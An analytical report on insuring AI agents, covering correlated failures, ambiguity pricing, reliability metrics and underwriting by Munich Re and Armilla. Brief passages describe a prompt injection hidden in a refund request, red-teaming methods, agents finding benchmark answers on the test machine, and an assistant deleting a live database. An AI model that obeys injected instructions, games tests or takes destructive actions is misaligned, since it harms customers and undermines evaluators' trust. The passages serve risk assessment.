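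The same proof puts a lower bound on the insurer's chance of ruin. If the insurer's assets fall short of $500,000 per policy by some fixed margin, its chance of failing in a given year approaches at least 10% as the pool grows. An insurer with 1,000 such policies would need about $500 million to be safe, although its expected claims are $50 million.

The market for models looks closer to the shared case than insurers would want. Trout and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three dominant providers. Suppose that these three split 80% of deployments equally, that an insurer's customers mirror the market, and that each provider has an independent one-in-ten chance of a defect like agent B's. The standard deviation of the average claim would then settle at about $69,000, which is less than half the figure for a single provider but about fifteen times the figure for 1,000 unrelated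 agents.

A provider can change many customers' risks at once without any malfunction. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues also mention that retiring a popular model forces many businesses to switch at about the same time.

One counterargument is that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Backups work well in an outage, which everyone notices, but they are less useful when a model keeps running and gives wrong answers, because the developer has to discover the problem before switching. Shared failures have not yet caused catastrophic losses. For now, insurers mostly exclude them or keep policy limits low, which leaves much of the risk with deployers.

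An insurer therefore has the strongest reason to charge for variance that its customers share, which does not always favour the steadier model. A popular model with a small chance of a defect that affects many customers at once could add more risk to an insurer's portfolio than a little-used model that often makes unrelated errors. If insurers priced this accumulation risk accurately, some companies would pay lower premiums for choosing a less popular model, even if it were less consistent.

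### When nobody knows the probability

These calculations assume that the chance of a defect is known, but for a new model it usually isn't. Economists call a probability ambiguous when there is too little data to estimate it or when experts disagree about it. Several surveys suggest that insurers charge more for ambiguous risks even when their best estimate of the probability is the same. The surveys all used hypothetical cases, and none concerned AI.

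Hogarth and Kunreuther surveyed the members of the Casualty Actuarial Society, a North American professional body, and 469 replied. Each priced a one-year warranty on a computer component that cost $100 to repair. In some versions of the question, failures would be random across machines, while in others a manufacturing flaw would make every machine fail or none, much like agent B's defect. The versions also differed in whether experts agreed on the probability of failure, but where they disagreed, the best estimate was the same figure.

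When failures were random and the probability was agreed, the expected loss averaged 85% of the price, so the actuaries added only a small margin. That share fell to 60% when the flaw was shared, 56% when the probability was ambiguous, and 36% when both were true, which corresponds to a price nearly three times the expected loss. Six actuaries refused to offer a price, and five of them had the version with both problems.

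In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) report median premiums from the same survey for a shared flaw with a 1% chance of occurring. The expected loss was $1 per machine, and the median premium was about $1.22 when experts agreed and $11.11 when they did not. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the increase is very large.

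They also surveyed underwriters. One scenario was an underground storage tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, which makes the expected loss $10,000. The average responses implied these premiums:

- $17,500 when both the probability and the size of the loss were clear
- $24,400 when the loss could be anything from zero to $2 million, with $1 million still the best estimate
- $27,000 when the probability was ambiguous but the size of the loss was clear
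- $32,300 when both were in doubt.

The increase from $17,500 to $24,400 is some of the most direct evidence that insurers charge for more than average harm. The underwriters charged 39% more because the size of the loss was uncertain, even though the best estimate of the expected loss did not change. But only 32 underwriters priced this scenario, and fewer than one in five recipients returned the questionnaire. Some underwriters may also have suspected that the true average was higher than the best estimate, in which case they were partly charging for expected loss.

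Reinsurers showed the same pattern, although only 9% of them replied. In interviews, they said they would probably charge more for cover if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, but they tended to refuse cover at any price if they thought important information was missing. A deployer that cannot explain how its agent works may therefore have trouble getting cover, however consistently the agent behaves.

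Some of this caution is justified. An insurer that underestimates a risk will tend to quote the lowest price and win the most customers, so every insurer has a reason to add a margin. Uncertainty about a probability also affects all policies together. In an example from Hogarth and Kunreuther, one expert puts the chance of a loss at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts them equally. Its best estimate is 20%, but if the higher figure is right, every policy is riskier than the insurer estimated. By the formula for a shared failure, the standard deviation of the average claim never falls below half the expected loss, however many policies the insurer sells.

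This does not explain all of the actuaries' behaviour. If every machine fails or none does, standard economic theory implies that only the best estimate of the probability of failure should affect the price, even for an insurer that dislikes risk. The actuaries still charged much more when the experts disagreed.

A later experiment gives weaker support than it first appears to. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for homes that might suffer $100,000 of damage from a fire, flood or hurricane. The average premium was $1,281 when two modelling firms agreed on a 1% chance of damage. It was 25% higher, at $1,596, when both firms gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher, at $1,668, when one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%. The difference between these two higher premiums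 was not statistically significant.

The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, not 1%. An insurer that averaged the figures this way would expect to lose $1,250 per home instead of $1,000, so a 25% higher premium would only match the higher expected loss. Cabantous and colleagues made a separate calculation to allow for this and still found an effect, but the average they used, $1,125, is too low. Most of the increase could therefore reflect average harm. The surveys from the early 1990s are better evidence on this point because respondents saw the same best estimate in every version.

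Ambiguity is closer than variance to the ordinary meaning of unpredictability. An agent that makes random errors at a well-known rate has variance but little ambiguity, while a new model may have behaved perfectly so far and still be highly ambiguous. A charge for ambiguity would favour models with long records. Since the most capable models are usually new, this might be one of the more direct ways for insurance to reward predictability over capability. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, also found that aversion to ambiguity was strongest for unlikely losses and weakened as losses became more probable. If insurers treat AI the same way, they will add the largest margins for rare failures and much smaller ones for everyday mistakes.

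### Companies that cannot pay

A company with few assets may have the opposite preference. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment proof if it cannot fully pay what it is legally liable for, and notes that this can be true of firms as well as individuals.

Suppose an uninsured start-up with $100,000 in assets runs one of the booking agents. With agent A it pays about $50,000 a year in compensation. With agent B it has a one-in-ten chance each year of owing $500,000, but it can hand over only $100,000 before it closes. Its expected payment is $10,000, and its customers bear the other $40,000 of expected harm. The start-up is $40,000 a year better off with the high-variance agent.

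The start-up also has too little reason to take care. If it could eliminate agent B's defect by spending $30,000 a year on checks, that would prevent $50,000 of expected harm, and a company that skipped the checks would be negligent under the Hand formula. But the checks would save the start-up only $10,000, so it is cheaper to skip them and risk a judgment it can't pay.

This reasoning is less persuasive if the start-up expects large profits later, because closing down would then cost it far more than $100,000. Its founders may also dread failure for personal reasons. The incentive to gamble is strongest for companies with little to lose, and it hardly applies to a major airline.

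Contractual caps on liability can have a similar effect on a provider with plenty of money. Suppose a provider had to reimburse an airline's losses up to $60,000 a year. Agent A's frequent small errors would cost the provider about $50,000 a year, while agent B's rare disasters would cost it an average of only $6,000. The provider would therefore gain more from preventing A's errors than B's. These figures show only the direction of the incentive, because under standard contracts the provider may owe nothing for wrong answers.

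One remedy is to require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. If the start-up had to insure itself for $500,000 at the premiums calculated earlier, it would pay $100,000 for agent B and about $56,000 for agent A, so it would now prefer agent A. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep companies with few assets out of a market. He also finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives if insurers can observe how much care a company takes, and to weaken them otherwise.

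For the booking agents, the insurer would have to know about agent B's defect before it caused any harm. In nine years out of ten, agent B would make no errors and agent A would make about 100, so an insurer that relied on the previous year's claims would usually give the discount to the wrong agent.

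## Can a model's predictability be measured apart from its capability?

An insurer that can't learn enough from last year's claims could test an agent before insuring it. Developers usually run a model once on each task in a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) and report its accuracy, the percentage of tasks it completes. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model would fail on the same tasks if it were run again.

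Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics of reliability, in four groups taken from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. They intend the metrics to be independent of accuracy, but achieve this only in part. Their overall reliability score still follows accuracy closely, although models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency.

### The twelve metrics

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
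|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether runs need similar time, money and computing |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
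| | Environment | How much accuracy survives when data formats or tool names change |
| | Wording | How much accuracy survives when users rephrase a request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it is 80% confident |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
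| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Outcome consistency is the closest to the ordinary idea of a steady model. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the metric is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it completes half the time scores 0.

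Suppose two agents both have 60% accuracy. If one has a 60% chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency is 0.2², or 0.04. If the other always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, it scores 1. These scores assume many runs of each task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task only five times. With so few runs, chance makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is, so the first agent would score about 0.23 on average.

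The other consistency metrics concern how the agent works. A refund agent might read the booking and then check the fare rules in one run, and reverse those steps in the next. Both runs would have the same mix of actions in a different order, which makes the agent's work harder to audit even if the customer gets the same answer.

The robustness metrics divide accuracy under a disturbance by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when customers rephrase their requests scores 0.9.

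Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in a narrow sense, for whether an agent's own confidence is a good guide to its success. They ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, then calculate the Brier score, which alone determines the group's result:

1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that was 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. Good scores would help an airline decide which requests to send to staff, but they matter less to an insurer, which mainly needs to forecast the total number of errors.

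For safety, another AI model reads the record of each run and gives any violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate requirement, because an agent could behave well 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the other 1% and still have a good average.

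This only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor one on 4%. Like an expected loss, the score doesn't account for variance. It also weights the worst violation only four times as heavily as a minor one, although real losses can differ by a factor of thousands.

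### What 15 models scored

The study covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, including airline tasks such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

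Where a model allowed it, they also turned off the randomness in its word choice, so repeated runs differed mainly because of small numerical differences in the computing. They warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be in normal use. To test robustness, they introduced faults into one in five tool calls and had a model rewrite each request five times, with typos and abbreviations.

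Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), while the reliability score rose from 0.69 to 0.85. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The scale exaggerates this contrast. Claude 3 Haiku's reliability was only 0.31 below the maximum, and Gemini 3.5 Flash closed about half of that gap. Over the same period, the error rate fell by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%. Reliability did improve more slowly, but the difference is smaller than the raw figures suggest. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight-line projection of the trend in their preprint would bring agents to perfect reliability within three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect going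 from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The agents performed well when tools broke but less well when the wording changed. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the models kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy on rephrased questions. On τ-bench, most models' most confident answers were no more accurate than answers picked at random. An airline using one of those models would therefore gain little by sending requests to staff when the model's confidence was low.

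The measurements have needed correction. In the preprint, the formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task without a unanimous result, so a task with four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. The Princeton researchers also discovered that agents could find the correct GAIA answers in a file on the test machine and on websites that copied the benchmark. They fixed these problems before publishing the final scores, but a buyer who relied on the early figures would have been misled.

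### How closely reliability follows accuracy

Across the 15 models on the tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. An extra 10 points of accuracy went with only about 0.026 of extra reliability, so Rabanser and colleagues are right that capability grew faster. But a buyer who chose on accuracy alone would still have got the third most reliable model.

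Most of this relationship comes from the Brier score, which correlates with accuracy at about 0.93. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score exactly equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident model can improve its score just by making fewer mistakes. About four-fifths of the 0.16 difference in reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash came from this group.

The consistency group correlates much more weakly with accuracy, at about 0.54. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to do a task. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, although Haiku completes 12.9% of tasks and Gemini completes 79.2%.

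That comparison is less striking because an agent that nearly always fails has little room to be inconsistent. At 12.9% accuracy, its outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.55, while at 50% accuracy it could fall to zero. The fairest comparisons are therefore between models of similar accuracy, and these still show large differences. GPT-5.5 completes 62.8% of GAIA tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.60, while another model on Princeton's list completes 68.5% and scores 0.84. Four models with accuracies between 31% and 34% range from 0.58 to 0.73.

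These gaps are the best evidence that consistency can be measured separately from capability. They would also let an insurer or buyer compare models with similar average performance, which a test of the predictability account requires. But the evidence comes from only two benchmarks, each run with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and other scaffolds could change the results.

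Sufficient capability might make the distinction between predictability and capability irrelevant, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think autonomous agents in high-stakes work would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of their failures stopped mattering. The threshold depends on the cost of a failure. An airline agent that handles 10,000 requests a year with 99.9% accuracy makes ten errors a year, which hardly matter at $100 each but would matter a great deal at $2 million each.

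### Succeeding every time

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use a simpler measure called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k runs. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The result is the share of those choices in which every run succeeded, and the researchers average it over all tasks.

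Pass^k differs between the two refund agents, although both are 90% accurate. Agent A, which fails only on bereavement fares, has a pass^10 of 0.90. Agent B, which fails at random, has a pass^10 of 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, to test agents that operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% of the tasks in all ten.

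Pass^k also depends on capability, because an agent that rarely succeeds will rarely succeed several times in a row. Dividing the rate for three runs by the rate for one run gives a rough idea of how much of an agent's success survives repetition:

| Model | Succeeds in one run | Succeeds in all three runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 0.79 |
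| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 0.70 |
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 0.67 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 15.2% | 0.60 |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 0.55 |

The more capable model was also steadier in every comparison here. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because an agent with the same independent chance p of success on every task would have a ratio of p², which rises with p. The models also ran in different scaffolds. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that more capable agents are generally more erratic.

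To look for the causes of the inconsistency, the researchers removed the randomness from how the models choose words. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. None of the three models became fully repeatable. Small differences on the screen may be one reason, since purely cosmetic changes cut Claude's rate from 61.2% to 55.7%.

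Vague instructions were a larger problem. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state the criteria for success explicitly, the rate for three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. The rates rose further, to between 63% and 71%, when a simulated user explained what had gone wrong and let the agent retry up to five times. That user could use the benchmark's scoring rules, so real customers would probably be less helpful.

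Agents can also fail because they choose a different plan each time. The researchers kept the clearer instructions, supplied plans, and refined those plans over two rounds. GPT-5's rate rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%.

An airline might therefore make its agent more consistent by writing better instructions, without changing the model or giving up capability. GPT-5's success rate in a single run also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%. An insurer that based its premiums only on which model the airline used would not account for these improvements.

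### Incidents per unit of use

Test scores are only a proxy for harm. Trout and colleagues also measure harm more directly by dividing an index of AI incidents by an index of AI use, and they consider the technology to be maturing. They check how much the ratio depends on particular data by leaving out one or two of its component series at a time.

If AI use grows tenfold while reported incidents triple, the ratio of incidents to use falls by 70%. But journalists may have lost interest in routine errors, or most of the new use may be low-risk work such as drafting emails. Leaving out individual data series would not correct a bias they all share, and counting incidents would not show whether the typical incident had become more expensive.

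Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, citing the progression from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. That progression is weak evidence that each use has become more dangerous, because the worst of a thousand incidents will usually be worse than the worst of ten even if the underlying risk hasn't changed. An insurer that covers all thousand still has to pay for the worst one.

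Incidents per use could fall even if consistency improves slowly. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model broke a rule on 64% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.70. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the figures were 6.4% and 0.60. Violations were a tenth as common but only slightly less severe, although the severity figure for GPT-5.5 is based on a handful of cases. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. If liability rewards lower average harm, it would favour the newer, more capable model even though that model's remaining failures are nearly as serious.

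### Rare failures and new versions

Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If an agent caused no disasters in 130 independent runs, its true disaster rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an airline with 10,000 requests a year would have 230 disasters. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a disaster, and more if the runs repeat the same few tasks. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which nobody could verify by this kind of testing alone.

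Running the test tasks more times would not reveal a defect that they never trigger. The booking agent whose defect appears one year in ten could score 1 for outcome consistency in all the good years. The metrics also average over tasks, so they do not measure whether failures would affect many customers or companies at the same time.

Rabanser and colleagues are more optimistic about early warning, arguing that their metrics could have exposed, before release, the weaknesses behind several real failures, such as when a Replit coding assistant deleted a live database and when an OpenAI agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. But they did not test the systems involved, and they matched the metrics to these failures afterwards, when it is much easier to choose the right test.

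The metrics also describe only one version of a model. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.80 for that model. GPT-5.5, released about four months later, had 79.5% and 0.83. These averages don't show whether GPT-5.5 fails on tasks that GPT-5.2 completed. Two versions could each complete 80% of tasks with perfect consistency and fail on entirely different tasks. After such an update, an airline that had learned to send bereavement fare requests to its staff would have them checking the wrong requests.

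Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compare two settings by counting the tasks that an agent newly completes in every run and those it no longer completes in every run. Before accepting a new version, a deployer could make the same comparison using its own requests as the tasks.

Evidence on models released since May 2026 is thin. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares agents before and after upgrades to GPT-5.6. The share of cases with tool errors fell by 11.7 to 16.6 percentage points, but the agents completed fewer workflows, partly because they often kept acting after finishing the part of the work that required intelligence. Exact duplicate calls rose by 4.8 to 8.5 points. Toloka sells data to AI developers, so its findings need independent confirmation. If they are confirmed, an airline that upgraded its refund agent might see fewer technical errors but still risk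 paying some customers twice.

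## What can an insurer see of a model's behaviour?

An insurer can question the applicant, test the agent before the policy starts and monitor its behaviour afterwards. Trout and colleagues describe these methods in the most detail. Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, so they are partly recommending methods their company sells. Other co-authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, and for OpenAI and Anthropic.

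### Questionnaires

Underwriters usually start with a questionnaire about the applicant's revenue, sector and customers. For an AI agent, Trout and colleagues would also ask whether it deals with the public, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it and how open-ended its work is. They would ask who in the company manages AI risk, and whether that person can explain the basic safeguards.

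One of these safeguards, the "rule of two", allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading input from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An airline's refund agent has all three, since it reads messages from strangers, opens bookings and pays out money. A fraudster could hide an instruction in a refund request and trick the agent into revealing another passenger's details.

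An insurer can learn from the answers how much damage an agent could do, but little about how often it goes wrong or how much its behaviour varies. The applicant's records are more useful for that. Trout and colleagues suggest looking at test logs, incident logs, reports of near misses and how often staff override the agent. If the airline's staff overruled 2% of the agent's decisions in May and 9% in June, something has probably changed, even if no customer has complained.

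But a questionnaire captures only one moment in the year, and applicants often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests but doesn't show that underwriters are too trusting, because the surveys asked different people different questions and a company can manage a risk adequately without a mature system.

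Underwriters can learn something about the underlying model without asking the applicant. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish status pages and reports on past failures, which give a partial basis for estimating how often their models fail. Too few failures have been recorded to calculate a reliable rate. Status pages also record outages better than wrong answers, so a model that misreads fare rules would probably be listed as working normally.

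### Tests before the policy starts

Benchmarks are the cheapest tests, because anyone can compare models on the same tasks. Trout and colleagues consider them useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but too coarse for pricing a particular deployment. Two airlines could give the same model very different instructions and powers, and its benchmark scores would not reflect the difference.

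The next step is to test the agent on the work it will do. For the refund agent, an insurer might take several hundred past requests, have the agent decide them again and compare its decisions with the correct ones. Trout and colleagues call this a performance evaluation and recommend it as a substitute for the claims history that insurers don't yet have. The evaluation tests the current system, whereas a claims history might cover systems that companies no longer use.

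A performance evaluation measures variance only if the insurer designs it to. The two refund agents described earlier are each 90% accurate, but A always fails on bereavement fares and B fails at random. If the insurer runs each request once, both score about 90%. Running each request several times would distinguish them. Breaking the results down by type of request would also work, because A would get every bereavement case wrong while B would get about a tenth of each type wrong. The breakdown needs fewer runs, but it works only if the insurer happens to choose the right categories.

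Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an agent misbehave. A tester might pose as a customer and try to talk the refund agent into paying $50,000 to one account. Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations for this, since an agent that refuses a request at first may give in by the tenth message. They also describe chaos testing, in which the tester introduces faults on purpose. In a system of several agents, the tester might corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others catch the error or pass it on.

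Red teaming is mainly evidence of how bad a failure could be, but it can also help to estimate how often losses will occur. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* proposes simulating a large number of attacks on a model's private data and using the success rate to make that estimate. The insurer also needs a forecast of how many real attacks to expect. If 1% of attacks succeed, an airline that faces 100 attacks a year should expect one loss, while an airline that faces 10,000 should expect 100.

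How much an insurer can learn from any of these tests depends on the access the applicant grants. Trout and colleagues want insurers to reward deeper access with lower premiums, but they acknowledge that it creates security risks and extra work. They also describe thorough underwriting of AI as very hands-on and too burdensome for many customers. Insurers will therefore probably know less about the agents of small companies, which a bad failure could bankrupt, than about those of large companies, which can afford the process.

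### Usage data and logs

Some motor insurers use a device in the car to record how a customer drives. Trout and colleagues propose something similar for agents, with model providers and cloud companies supplying the data. An insurer could see which version of a model a customer is using, which tools the agent calls and in what order, how often it makes payments, and whether requests for human approval appear when they should. The insurer would know the day the airline's agent moved to a new version, and could check whether the number of refunds jumped.

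Usage data would be the best evidence of changes between versions, but insurers' use of it is still mostly a plan. Trout and colleagues place it in a second stage of the market and expect insurers to rely on frequent audits and repeated tests until then. A log can also record a $400 refund without showing whether the fare rules allowed it, so someone still has to check a sample of the decisions.

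Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who runs the AI auditing firm Eticas, complains about the same gap in *From Audit to Insurance* (Dawson, 2026). She says that most safety work takes place early in development and that auditors often have "zero visibility" of risks further downstream. Eticas sells audits of systems in use and is a partner of the insurance company Armilla, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

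Logs matter after a loss too, especially if the policy excludes failures of the underlying model. The insurer then has to work out whether the model or the customer's software caused the error, which Trout and colleagues say is often impossible without proper records. They suggest running the same prompt on the model by itself. One run is not enough if the model is inconsistent. If it makes a particular error one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that the error will not appear in ten reruns, and the insurer could wrongly blame the customer's software.

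### Munich Re's performance cover

The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its policies pay if a model misses an agreed target. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* describes a version that Munich Re offers with another insurer, Mosaic, for losses of up to €15 million. A vendor might promise that its fraud detector will identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions, and the policy would cover what the vendor owes its customer if the detector falls short. Before accepting the target, the underwriters compare the model's past predictions with what happened, and this comparison continues during the policy.

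According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its underwriters assess a model in two steps. They first review how the developer built the model, including whether the training data were representative, and how the developer monitors and updates it. They then use the model's past performance to estimate the chance that it will underperform. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023) lists the performance data that Munich Re reviews as stress-test results and variation over time and across subsets of the data. This is direct evidence that at least one insurer looks for some kinds of behavioural variance.

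Munich Re has good reason to look at variation over time. Suppose a model values 1,000 homes a year with an average error rate of 5%, and the policy pays if more than 70 of a year's valuations are wrong. If the error rate is 5% every year and the errors are independent, the chance of a payment in any year is well under 1%. If the rate is instead 3% in half the years and 7% in the rest, the average is still 5%, but the policy will pay in nearly one year out of four.

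Some of the statistics behind this kind of cover are public. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, a paper with four co-authors from Munich Re, estimate how often a model that predicts a number will be wrong by more than an acceptable margin. One of their examples is a model that predicts the health of a battery. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

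1. Take past cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Count the misses, meaning cases where the prediction was wrong by more than the margin.
3. Estimate the chance of a miss as (misses + 1) / (cases + 1).

If 49 of 999 batteries were misses, the estimate would add one miss and one battery, giving 50/1,000, or 5%. The extra miss makes the estimate slightly cautious. Singh and colleagues prove that, on average, the estimate is no lower than the true chance of a miss, whatever pattern the errors follow. An insurer therefore does not have to assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other standard shape.

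The proof requires past and future cases to be alike. The full method relaxes this by giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones. For example, if more of the insured batteries will be in hot climates than before, past results from hot climates count for more. But the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer must stay the same. If an airline changes its fare rules, the correct answer to the same refund request changes, and reweighting old cases would not show how well the agent will handle the new rules. Prosiegel lists this second kind of change as a separate risk.

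The method also estimates an average over all cases. A 5% estimate could mean that the model misses 5% of every type of battery, or that it misses half of one uncommon type and almost none of the others. An insurer has to examine each type separately to find out which is true.

Generative models are harder to assess because many of their tasks have no single correct answer. Munich Re would therefore tie the cover to one specified task, limit the model's inputs, and agree with the provider on exactly what counts as a hallucination. The model should be tested on the whole range of inputs, or at least a representative sample. Under these terms, an airline might be able to insure an agent that answers questions about bereavement fares, but not one that answers anything a passenger might ask.

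For generative models, Munich Re develops the tests together with the provider, so both can see how the model performed, while the provider's customers see the level the provider guarantees. The requirements do not include running each input several times. This matters little for a conventional fraud detector, which normally gives the same transaction the same score, but it matters more for a language model, whose answers can change from one run to the next.

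Updates are a particular problem when the insured company builds its product on someone else's model. If the underlying model gets significantly worse, or Munich Re expects it to, Munich Re says it could pause the cover or adjust the guaranteed threshold or the fee. This protects the insurer from variation between versions by returning some of that risk to the customer, perhaps when the customer most needs cover.

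Munich Re is still researching better methods. Its *Generating content with AI* lists projects on uncertainty estimates for language models that face unfamiliar data, and on errors that several models make together. The page also notes that failure rates are technically difficult to quantify. The evidence that insurers can measure a model's performance is therefore strong for narrow predictions with a long record, such as fraud scores, and much weaker for agents.

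### Armilla's cover against decline

Armilla, a start-up that sells AI insurance through Lloyd's, covers legal claims if the insurer judges that the AI has performed below initial expectations. A single mistake does not trigger a payment, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla reposted. The policy could pay, for example, if a chatbot gave correct information 95% of the time at first and later only 85% of the time.

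Of the three products, this comes closest to insuring unpredictability. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time from its first day makes as many mistakes as one whose accuracy has fallen to 85%, but only the second has behaved differently from the forecast. The insurer can still refuse to cover a chatbot that performs badly from the start. Tom Graham of Chaucer, one of the insurers behind the policies, told the Financial Times that his group would not cover systems it considered too prone to breakdown.

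Armilla said that its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected. But one wrong answer about bereavement fares does not show that the chatbot did. An airline would need records of the chatbot's accuracy over time, and Air Canada gave the tribunal none.

An insurer can easily detect a large decline in a chatbot's accuracy, but a small one is much harder to detect. A chatbot that was still 95% accurate would almost never score 85% or less on a random sample of 100 answers. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 94%, an insurer would need to check about 4,000 answers. For an airline with 10,000 requests a year, that is 40% of them, and someone would have to decide whether each answer was right.

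Armilla also offers a warranty. Its *AI Insurance* describes this as a way for vendors to guarantee that a product will meet agreed metrics, such as accuracy or bias. Armilla (2025) gives the example of MKIII, a company whose model predicts which borrowers will default. Armilla tested the model's performance, fairness and robustness, and the warranty pays if accuracy falls below the verified threshold. MKIII's model is unusually easy to assess because it draws on more than five million historical loan records, and borrowers eventually repay or default, which shows whether a prediction was right. Few companies have comparable evidence for an agent they began using last year.

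Armilla, an insurtech company, says it does not need years of insurance claims to assess a risk. Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, quotes its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, as saying that the company can project the probability of a model failing. That is plausible for a defined task with plenty of test data. However, an older launch notice from Armilla describes an assessment that takes "just a few hours". That is enough time for thousands of automated tests, but they cannot show how the model will perform six months later, so the insurer has to measure again during the policy.

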